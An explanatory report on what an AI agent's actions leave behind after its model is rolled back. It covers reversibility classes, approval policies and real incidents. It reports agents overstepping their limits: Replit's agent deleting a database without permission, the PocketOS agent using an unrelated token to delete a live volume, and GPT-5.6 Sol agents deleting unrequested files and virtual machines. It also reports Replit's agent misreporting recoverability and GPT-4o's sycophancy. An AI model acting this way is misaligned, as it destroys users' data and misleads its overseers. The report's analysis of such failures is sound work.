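# What remains of an AI agent's actions after its model is rolled back

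## What does rolling back a model change, and what does it leave in place?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by writing files, sending messages or paying bills. The developer makes the model, and the deployer, usually a separate organisation, puts the agent to use. When a new version of a model is faulty, the quickest remedy is often a model rollback, which means replacing the new version with an earlier one.

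Rolling back a model changes how the agent acts from then on but doesn't undo what it has already done. If the faulty version paid the wrong supplier, the supplier still has the money after the rollback. Any change an agent has made outside its own stored state is an external effect. Undoing external effects is a separate job, and much of it falls to people who have no access to the model.

### How an agent acts

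A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot pay anyone on its own. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions it requests, stores its state and enforces its permissions.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop asking for a refund on a broken lamp. The harness sends the model her message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request to another program or service, to refund $40 on the order. The harness checks that the agent has permission and passes the request to the shop's payment company. The company moves the money and sends back a confirmation, which the harness adds to the conversation before calling the model again. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing and planning again, and notes that coding agents routinely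 repeat it for minutes or hours.

By the end of the cycle, the refund appears in the payment company's books, the customer's bank account, and perhaps an automatic email, none of which the model's developer controls.

### Four things that can go back

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it responds. Rolling back a model means sending requests to an older set of weights that the developer has kept. Deployers can often do this themselves, because the model is just a setting in the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can switch models with a one-line command that names the version, according to Anthropic's documentation.

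Rolling back a model's weights does not change the conversation, which is stored separately. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends it the conversation with each call, and a different model can continue it. Anthropic relies on this in ordinary service. When its safety filters block a request to its Fable 5 model, Anthropic by default re-runs the request in the same conversation on a model from its less capable Opus line. The replacement model reads everything the earlier model wrote, including its mistakes. To return the conversation to an earlier state, someone has to remove the messages after that point.

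Rolling back the model does not by itself change the agent's stored state, which includes the notes, task lists and saved credentials that the harness keeps between sessions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which models played the card game *Slay the Spire* and could keep notes in files. The notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved the older Opus 4.8's. If good notes help that much, a faulty version's bad notes can presumably mislead whichever model reads them next. If the deployer has a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the stored state from an earlier point, it can restore that copy. Otherwise, it has to check the notes by hand.

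The outside world is everything else, including other companies' databases, customers' inboxes, bank accounts and servers running new code. It has no checkpoint to restore and no single owner. A model rollback replaces the weights and leaves the conversation, the stored state and the outside world unchanged.

Zhai and colleagues explain why the outside world is harder to restore by using a coarser division of an agent's state, into epistemic state and world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. A deployer can always revert this, because it is only data. The world state is the set of changes the agent has made to its surroundings. Whether those changes can be reversed depends on the actions that made them, not on how capable the agent is afterwards. Zhai and colleagues point out that even a better planner or a more capable model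 cannot unsend an email that has arrived or reverse a payment that has settled.

The paper considers a user who changes her mind halfway through a task, with the same model running throughout. Its argument also applies to a faulty model, because it depends only on what the agent has done, not on why anyone wants it undone. But the argument rests on definitions, so a deployer cannot use it to estimate how many of its agents' actions will be permanent. The word "always" is also not quite accurate for stored state. Anyone can recover an earlier version of a conversation by shortening it, but a notes file that the agent has overwritten contains only its latest version.

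### The output commit problem

Computer scientists met the same limit in the 1980s. In a distributed system, programs on separate machines share a job and send each other messages. Any of them may crash, so each saves its state from time to time as a checkpoint and, after a crash, resumes from the last one. If it sent a message to another program after that checkpoint, that program can go back too. But some messages leave the system and have effects that it cannot reverse, such as a cash machine handing out notes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002), the standard survey of the field, uses "outside world" as a technical term for the input and output devices that cannot roll back.

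The difficulty of safely sending output to that outside world is called the output commit problem. The classic solution is to hold the output until the system has saved enough information to restore, after any later crash, the state that produced it. One way to do this is to log every unpredictable event and, after a crash, replay the events in their original order. The cash machine's program then recovers with a record of having paid out.

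*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies an old problem with rollback to agents, citing a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. In its example, an agent transfers $500 to a payee named Bob and then crashes, and its harness returns it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The transfer is still in the bank's records but no longer in the agent's state. The agent may well pay Bob again, which is a separate danger. The paper also notes that Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns developers that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it.

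The classic solution is of limited help with a faulty model because it is designed for cases where the output was correct. It updates the program's memory to match what has happened in the world. After rolling back a bad model version, the deployer has a sound agent again but still needs to bring the world into line with what a sound agent would have done, and no checkpoint of the agent helps with that.

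### Two withdrawals

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The timetable comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update went out over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering users and, more seriously, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, as a quick partial remedy. On Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a post of 29 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users were back on the old version and paid users were still waiting.

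The rollback ended the flattery, but the update had already been live for most of five days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some of the update's answers endorsed harmful and delusional statements, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. If a user resigned from her job on the Saturday because ChatGPT had encouraged the idea, the rollback on Tuesday did not restore her job. OpenAI did not mention any attempt to reach people who had acted on such advice, or estimate how many there were, in either of its two statements. Doing so would have been hard because these effects passed through users' own decisions, which a harness does not record the way it can record a tool call.

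Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, by contrast, followed a government order. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic released both on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from using them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

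The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when Fable 5 went offline, using a script that greeted the model about once a minute. It was still answering at 9:57 pm, but at 9:59 he got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. That was four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. It was also about nine hours after a telephone call in which officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic and the government spent part of that time arguing, so the delay is a better guide to how long a withdrawal can take when the parties disagree about whether it should happen than to how fast Anthropic can technically switch off a model.

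The cut-off stopped new requests to the two models but left Anthropic's other models running. Anthropic did not replace Fable 5 on the interface that Willison used, so anyone running an agent there had to choose another model, and an agent in the middle of a task would have received an error instead of its next step. Customers kept whatever the models had already produced, which can be substantial. Stripe, the payments company, had reported from early testing that Fable 5 carried out a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Withdrawing the model would not have undone such work, so the customer's own engineers would have had to remove any fault found in it later.

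Nobody had shown that agents running on Fable 5 had done damage, so Anthropic had nothing to repair, and the case can't be used to judge how well it would have handled repairs. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days for safety work, so it could have reviewed the whole period of release. Access returned in stages, first to a set of US organisations using Mythos 5 and then, on 1 July, to Fable 5's users worldwide, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

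### Counting the actions

How much a faulty version leaves behind depends heavily on how long it was running. The exposure window is the time from its first action to the moment it stops acting, and it gives a simple estimate of the work ahead:

**actions to examine = number of agents × actions per hour × exposure window in hours**

The window includes the time needed to notice the fault and to roll back the model. With GPT-4o, noticing the fault took about three days and the rollback took about one.

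Take an invented company with forty agents, each of which makes 15 changes an hour. (Reading a file or looking up a price changes nothing and does not count.) A faulty model version goes live, the staff discover the fault after 5 hours, and the rollback takes 1 hour more. The window is 6 hours, and 40 × 15 × 6 comes to 3,600 actions. The split between kinds of action is invented too:

| Kind of action | Per hour | In 6 hours |
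|---|---|---|
| Record edits | 360 | 2,160 |
| Messages | 150 | 900 |
| Payments | 60 | 360 |
| Code deployments | 20 | 120 |
| Agreements | 10 | 60 |
| **Total** | **600** | **3,600** |

Every hour of delay adds 600 actions, including 60 payments. If this company had waited for its developer to make the switch, a delay as long as Anthropic's on 12 June would have added about 2,780 actions, and one as long as OpenAI's 24-hour rollback would have added 14,400. A deployer that can pause its own agents or point them at another model has good reason to do so without waiting for the developer.

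The formula assumes that all forty agents use the faulty version until the end of the last hour. If they switched to the old version one by one at an even pace during that hour, the total would be nearer 3,300. The bigger uncertainty is whether the window has closed at all. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) warns that halting an agentic system at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Jobs that an agent has already scheduled are an obvious way for that to happen. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, the models found that nobody had stopped the system. Reported incidents are a skewed sample, and most of these did not involve a company's fleet of agents, but the figure is a reason not to assume that the window closed cleanly after six hours.

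The company has to examine all 3,600 actions to find out which ones need correcting. A faulty version may have handled most of them well, and the fault may affect only one kind of task. The number of actions also doesn't show where most of the effort will go. A few people with a good backup might correct 2,160 record edits in an afternoon, while 60 agreements might take lawyers months. The effort depends on whether the company can return something exactly to its earlier state (restoration), can only offset the action with a new one, such as a refund (compensation), or can do neither.

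## Which agent actions can be undone in principle?

Researchers have proposed several schemes for sorting actions by how fully they can be undone. Most are designed for use before an action, when the harness must either let the agent act or ask a person first. A company can also use them when cleaning up afterwards.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the world outside the agent:

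| Class | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing in the world | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | A second action exactly undoes it | Creating a file, which deleting it undoes |
| Compensable | Nothing exactly undoes it, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Sending an email (then a correction), booking a ticket (then cancelling for a fee) |
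| Irreversible | Nothing compensates for it, or the cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting data that has no backup |

An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. In symbols, exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id.

"Idempotent" is an unfortunate name for Zhai and colleagues' class of actions that never need repair. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and their formula defines the class that way. But many idempotent actions do change the world. Setting a lamp's price to $40 twice has the same result as setting it once, and either way the old price is gone. A deployer who followed the formula would therefore classify price changes as never needing repair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and its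 *Class ToolAnnotations* lists "read-only" and "idempotent" as separate properties of a tool.

From the classes Zhai and colleagues derive a single number for a task, the reversibility ratio:

**reversibility ratio = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all tools available for the task**

Suppose the shop's agent has eight tools. Five look things up, one edits internal notes, one sends email and one issues refunds. Its ratio is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool, so it doesn't support Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that, on average, at least a quarter of this agent's actions will be hard to undo. If the agent only looks up orders, none of its actions are hard to undo, but its ratio is still 0.75. In their own event-planning test, the ratio is 0.25, so the formula predicts at least 11 hard-to-undo actions in a 15-step plan. But eight of the 15 steps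 only search for things or write drafts, which leaves at most seven.

Zhai and colleagues use the classes to explain their argument that better planning cannot undo an action already taken. Suppose an action turns out to conflict with what the user wants. If it changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If it is reversible, the agent must perform the inverse action, which usually takes little effort. If it is compensable, the agent must compensate for its effects, and if it is irreversible, the user can't fully get what she wants. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only changing the tools can reduce these consequences, for example by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

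These results all follow directly from the definitions. For example, a compensable action is by definition one that takes money or effort to put right. The results' practical use therefore depends on classifying each email or payment correctly.

The definitions also contain two words whose meaning varies with circumstances, "acceptable" and "prohibitive". Whether the cost of a repair is prohibitive depends partly on the skill of whoever does it. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a customer's record, a capable model might rebuild most of it from old invoices and emails at a price the company is happy to pay. The better model would then have lowered the cost after all, by moving the deletion from one class to another.

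### Five levels and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter standard for exact reversal and add a level for actions that are recoverable only with difficulty. They attach a suggested policy to each level:

| Level | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
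| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act without approval |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. First, the earlier state must be recorded in full in a version history or a prior-state copy, which is a record of what a change will overwrite, made before the change. Second, the acting party must already have the right to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

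Suppose an agent changes the price of a lamp in an online shop from $40 to $4. The shop's system keeps old prices, and the agent has permission to edit prices, so it can restore the $40 price in a second. But if the page was public for an hour and twelve people ordered lamps, restoring the price doesn't undo their orders.

Disclosure always violates the condition about outsiders. A backup can restore a mailbox, but it cannot change what a reader has learned or copied. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message. A deployer can adjust many of their ratings to suit its own systems, but it cannot adjust this one as long as the action discloses something.

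They treat side notifications more leniently. If closing a support ticket also automatically emails the customer, they rate the action by whether the agent can reopen the ticket. They acknowledge that the line between the two cases needs clearer guidance, and that a reviewer who counts every notification will give higher ratings.

### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi applied their levels to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They rated 333 as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are irreversible and 15% are restorable.

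These are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, and the authors warn against treating them as rates of irreversible behaviour in practice. A tool's basic rating reflects the broadest thing it can do, so a tool that mostly makes harmless changes can still count as irreversible. The ratings also don't show how often agents call each tool. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that directly modify their surroundings grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change anything make up 38% of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's set.

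Tool makers can also label their own tools through MCP, with hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether it deals with outside parties. A maker can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that software must distrust the hints unless it trusts the server.

Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own levels and compared the results with their own labels for the 481 tools where they could. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The level based on the hints was more severe for 85 of these and milder for 33. Some differences were inevitable, because no combination of hints means "compensable". Neither set of labels is known to be right, so they present the figure as a rate of disagreement rather than error.

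The one-quarter disagreement rate understates the problem for repair, because most of the agreement concerns tools that change nothing. Of the 178 comparable tools that Waghmare and Sufi judged to change something, 95, or more than half, had hints that differed from the pair's ratings. Ten tools they rated irreversible had hints marking them read-only.

Many tools have no label to compare. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry and got 195 of them to run. Of the 2,766 tools on the 195, 58.8% carried no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of better-known servers, so studies of popular tools probably overstate how common labelling is.

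Sufi then reviewed 150 of the 536 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, while 67 were more severe and six were milder. This was a weak check, since Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. The authors say the match rate is neither a measure of accuracy nor evidence of independent agreement.

Still, most of the mismatches were between the two extremes. The review confirmed 28 of 34 no-effect ratings and 30 of 34 irreversible ones, but only 17 of the 80 in between. Of the 31 tools the draft rated restorable, only one kept that rating. The paper attributes the differences partly to assumptions about whether outsiders can see a change and who can reverse it. Those are two of the three conditions for restoration, and both have to be guessed when a tool is rated in general rather than for a particular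 use.

People and models agree better on the simpler question of whether a tool is destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models separately judge 366 tools. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The models agreed on 89% of the tools, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Two people then labelled 60 of the tools and agreed on a joint label for each. They were sure about 56, and their labels matched the models' on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had labelled the tool destructive, but the people thought its effects were reversible or harmless. A deployer can probably get a dependable list of dangerous tools this way, though the list won't show which effects the deployer could repair.

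### How often such a policy would ask for approval

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see what the levels would mean in practice. The agents in these benchmarks handle tasks such as airline bookings, shop orders and office work. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The tested policy requires approval before any call rated compensable or worse. It also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

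In the 1,209 ordinary runs, the agent made 8,761 calls, and the policy would have required approval for 1,904 of them (22%), or about 1.6 per run. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request.

A much simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have produced 1,895 approval requests, so the five levels spared the user no requests. Restorable actions are the only changes the policy allows without asking the user, and hardly any of the calls were restorable. In a simulation, saving a copy of a private file before the agent added text to it removed one request from the ordinary runs.

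The other 949 runs contained instructions planted by an attacker. The attacker succeeded in 47 of them, and in 29 of those the authors could identify the action responsible. Their policy would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 under the cruder rule. All 11 extra cases come from treating a web visit as a way for data to leak. A replay can't show whether the user would have refused, or what the agent would have tried next.

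### Searching for a way back at run time

Waghmare and Sufi rely on ratings that someone wrote in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead has the software look for a way to undo each change just before an agent makes it.

POLAR relies on a person to record in advance how each tool's effects might be undone. Another tool may reverse them exactly, the same tool may be able to undo them while some condition holds, or another tool may partly make up for them at a stated loss. The effects cannot be undone if the tool uses up something irreplaceable or sends something to the outside world. At run time, POLAR checks these records against the current database and tries to assemble a sequence of undo steps.

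Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. For an exact reversal, the score is the entry writer's confidence in it. For partial compensation, the score is that confidence × (1 − loss). For example, if the confidence in undoing a flight change is 0.95 and the loss from the fare difference is 0.10, the step scores 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. The flight change would pass on its own, but if the sequence also included emailing the passenger a travel voucher, that step would score 0 and POLAR would block both.

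Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom customer service. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while five did worse on retail. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 833 of them because they would have affected someone outside. Many of the blocked retail calls were returns and exchanges, which a customer may well have asked for. We can't tell how much damage POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

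It's also unclear whether searching for an inverse helped. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues limited POLAR to exact inverses between tools. The airline system has none, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The task score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so the whole gain may come from refusing to act.

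POLAR is attractive to a company doing repairs because it proposes undo steps and takes the current state of the database into account. But it depends on handwritten entries as much as Waghmare and Sufi's ratings do. If the person writing them forgets that a tool also emails the customer, POLAR may approve the call. It also doesn't run the undo steps to check that they work.

### Why the same tool can belong in different classes

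Much of the disagreement over ratings comes from rating a whole tool when the rating should depend on the particular call. For example, a database tool that accepts any command can count customer records in one call and delete them in the next. Waghmare and Sufi handle this with rules that lower the level for narrow, recognised forms of a call and leave everything else at the tool's basic level. Such rules need care, because a command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still trigger a function that changes data.

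Whether an action can be undone also depends on where the agent takes it. Deleting a folder matters little on a test machine, can be reversed if the system keeps old versions, and is permanent if it doesn't. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, even closing a browser tab destroyed an unsaved draft in some browsers but not in others.

Actions usually become harder to undo as time passes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve kinds of action, rates a trade as partially reversible within its cancellation window and a released wire transfer as irreversible. Backups also expire, and colleagues base further work on a record without knowing that it's wrong.

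An action's class also depends on who is trying to undo it. An agent that can close invoices but not reopen them can't undo a closure, while an accountant might do it in a minute. Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by what the acting party can do, which makes sense when deciding whether to let an agent act alone. After a model rollback, the company can get help from anyone, including its administrators and its bank, so some actions that Waghmare and Sufi call hard to recover will be routine to undo.

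### Sorting the 3,600 actions

The invented company in the previous section has 3,600 actions to examine. Here is how a typical action in each group would come out under Zhai and colleagues' four classes and Waghmare and Sufi's five levels:

| Group | Actions | Four classes | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record edits | 2,160 | Reversible | Restorable, if all three conditions hold |
| Messages | 900 | Compensable | Irreversible, if they went to outsiders |
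| Payments | 360 | Irreversible once settled | Hard to recover, because the payee has to return the money |
| Code deployments | 120 | Reversible | Hard to recover, if customers lost service |
| Agreements | 60 | Compensable, if a fee ends them | Hard to recover, because the other side has to consent |

If all the payments have settled and all the messages went to customers, the company has 360 irreversible actions under the four classes and 900 under the five levels, with no overlap. Zhai and colleagues hold that a correction can make up for an email, while Waghmare and Sufi hold that nothing can make the reader unlearn what it said. Neither view suits all 900 messages. A correction is enough for a customer who got the wrong delivery date, but no follow-up message will help if the agent sent her another customer's medical details. It seems more useful to keep "irreversible" for cases like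 the second, where the company can neither restore the earlier state nor offer acceptable compensation.

Some of the agent's payments may still be waiting to settle, and the company can try to cancel those. A regular supplier will probably return a mistaken payment or credit it against the next bill, but a fraudster who tricked the agent into paying will not.

The company should be able to restore most of the edited records if it has copies of the earlier versions. The exceptions are edits that outsiders have relied on, such as changes to prices on a public page, and edits that overwrote the only copy of something.

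Engineers can often restore the old version of code quickly, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* grades deployment to production as irreversible. Both can be true because the new code may have lost orders or altered data while it was running, and restoring the old code doesn't repair that damage. Each of the 120 deployments can therefore have further effects that the original count of 3,600 leaves out.

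The 60 agreements are the smallest group and the hardest to sort in bulk. One may allow cancellation for a fixed fee and another may bind the company for three years, so someone has to read them all.

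## What was lost and what was recovered in real incidents?

When an agent deletes data, the owner can recover it exactly if a copy survives and someone can reach it. Recovery depended on this in all five incidents below, which date from July 2025 to November 2026. One of them, the loss of a television series, was probably a person's mistake, not an agent's.

| Incident | What went | What came back | Who could restore it |
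|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's database | The database | Replit, from saved copies |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and its backups | All the data, about three days later | Railway, the hosting company |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026: Joey Kudish | Files in his home folder | His files | Kudish, from backups |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: Bruno Lemos | A live database | He had a copy about an hour old | Lemos |
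| GPT-5.6 Sol: Matt Shumer | Nearly all the files on his Mac | Nothing, according to a report of 19 July | Apparently nobody |
| Television series, October 2026 | The finished edit | Nothing, but the raw footage survived | Nobody |
| Law professor, November 2026 | A syllabus and a year of notes | All the files | The professor, through Dropbox |

### Replit

Replit makes a tool that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 its agent deleted a database that Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, was working with, without his permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that Replit's "checkpoints" reversed the deletion, according to company spokesperson Patrick Purvis. These checkpoints are saved copies of a customer's project, not of the agent's own state. The article mentions no permanent loss and gives no time for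 either the deletion or the recovery.

Lemkin's bigger problem was that the agent wrongly told him the database could not be restored. Purvis said this had misled Lemkin, and that Replit had since made the agent search the company's documentation so that its answers would be more accurate. An owner who believes such a message may spend days rebuilding data by hand that could have been restored from a backup.

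### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent hit a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at PocketOS's hosting company.

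To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request. The agent had assumed that the volume belonged only to the test copy, but the volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

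Retellings have confused some of the details. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), for instance, says the agent deleted the company's code. The post by Crane, the founder, and the account from Railway, the hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agree that the agent deleted data using a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains.

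Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower ones, down to a single project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab's limits restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on which operations it can carry out. Even a narrower token, if it could edit the live system's domains, could presumably have deleted its data.

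Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could use was three months old, because the backups Railway offers customers had disappeared with the volume. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

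A post in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) appears to show Crane announcing on 27 April that Railway had recovered all his missing data. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" against events such as fires and hardware failures, even for customers who have set up no backups. The customer's screen had shown no sign that any data survived.

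PocketOS therefore got its records back, but it and its customers lost a weekend. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that he expected weeks of work to match his billing records to the three-month-old database. The recovery should have removed most of that work, though someone would still have had to merge in any bookings the firms took in the meantime.

The recovery also depended on which command the agent used. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer had wiped the contents of a database and asked for the same rescue. The reply was that the two situations were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume. This customer's volume still existed, and only the data inside it was gone. If the PocketOS agent had made the seemingly smaller mistake of emptying the database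 instead of deleting its volume, Crane might not have recovered his data.

A person clicking "delete" on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent's request went through an older route that had no such delay, though Railway has since added one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and within days three developers reported separate losses while using it for coding.

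The worst incident was Matt Shumer's, on 10 July. He was running Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with full access to his Mac. During a cleanup job, one of the helper agents it had started got a folder's location wrong and ran a command to delete his home folder, which holds a user's own files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) records that Shumer stopped the process after much of the damage was done, but in a message quoted in Chinese by 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, the agent wrote that it had stopped the process itself. Most of the files were already gone by then. The command deletes files outright instead of moving them to the Trash, and 鹭羽 reported on 19 July that Shumer could not get them back. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contacted him to offer help, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

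Bruno Lemos asked a model for a small set of test data. The model produced it, ran some tests and then began clearing data, which emptied the tables of his live database. It couldn't restore a backup automatically, but Lemos had made one by hand about an hour earlier, so he could lose at most that hour's changes. Joey Kudish's agent also finished its task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a helper agent, which deleted files from his home folder. He recovered from backups.

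OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before the release. In one internal case, a user approved the deletion of three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their working files. When the user objected, the agent stopped and acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

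On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the most common cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. A computer keeps the location of the user's home folder in a setting called HOME. The model would try to point HOME at a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. This usually happened when the user had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files an agent can touch) and no automatic review of its actions. The explanation fits Shumer's case and perhaps Kudish's, but not the cases of the database and the virtual machines, where the model went beyond what the user had asked for.

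OpenAI planned to change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer permissions and add technical barriers against deleting system folders, it-daily reported. A later account, 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, describes the fault as mitigated. These measures protect files that still exist, but users whose home folders had already been deleted needed a backup, because neither the fix nor a return to the older GPT-5.5 could restore their files.

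### The television series

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, five weeks before its premiere. The paper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarized the loss as "many hundred days" of work.

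The broadcaster, TV4, disputes the part about AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said that no agent had "acted independently" and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this didn't rule out AI involvement. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation then found that a person had deleted the series and no AI was involved. Some doubt remains because TV4 wasn't running the server and has published little detail. But a named executive and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources, so it would be wrong to count this as an agent's mistake.

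The case is still useful because the repair would have been the same whoever deleted the edit. Mastiff's backup system failed, so nobody could restore the edit, but the raw footage survived and the editors could make it again. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November into 2027. A new cut of the same footage won't be identical to the old one, so it compensates for the loss without restoring what was deleted. Viewers will probably never notice the difference, but the production company has to pay for the same work twice.

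### The law professor's notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. It had done so by the time he came back from lunch, though exactly how long it took is unclear. He learned of the deletion from a message in which Claude admitted the mistake, according to Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*.

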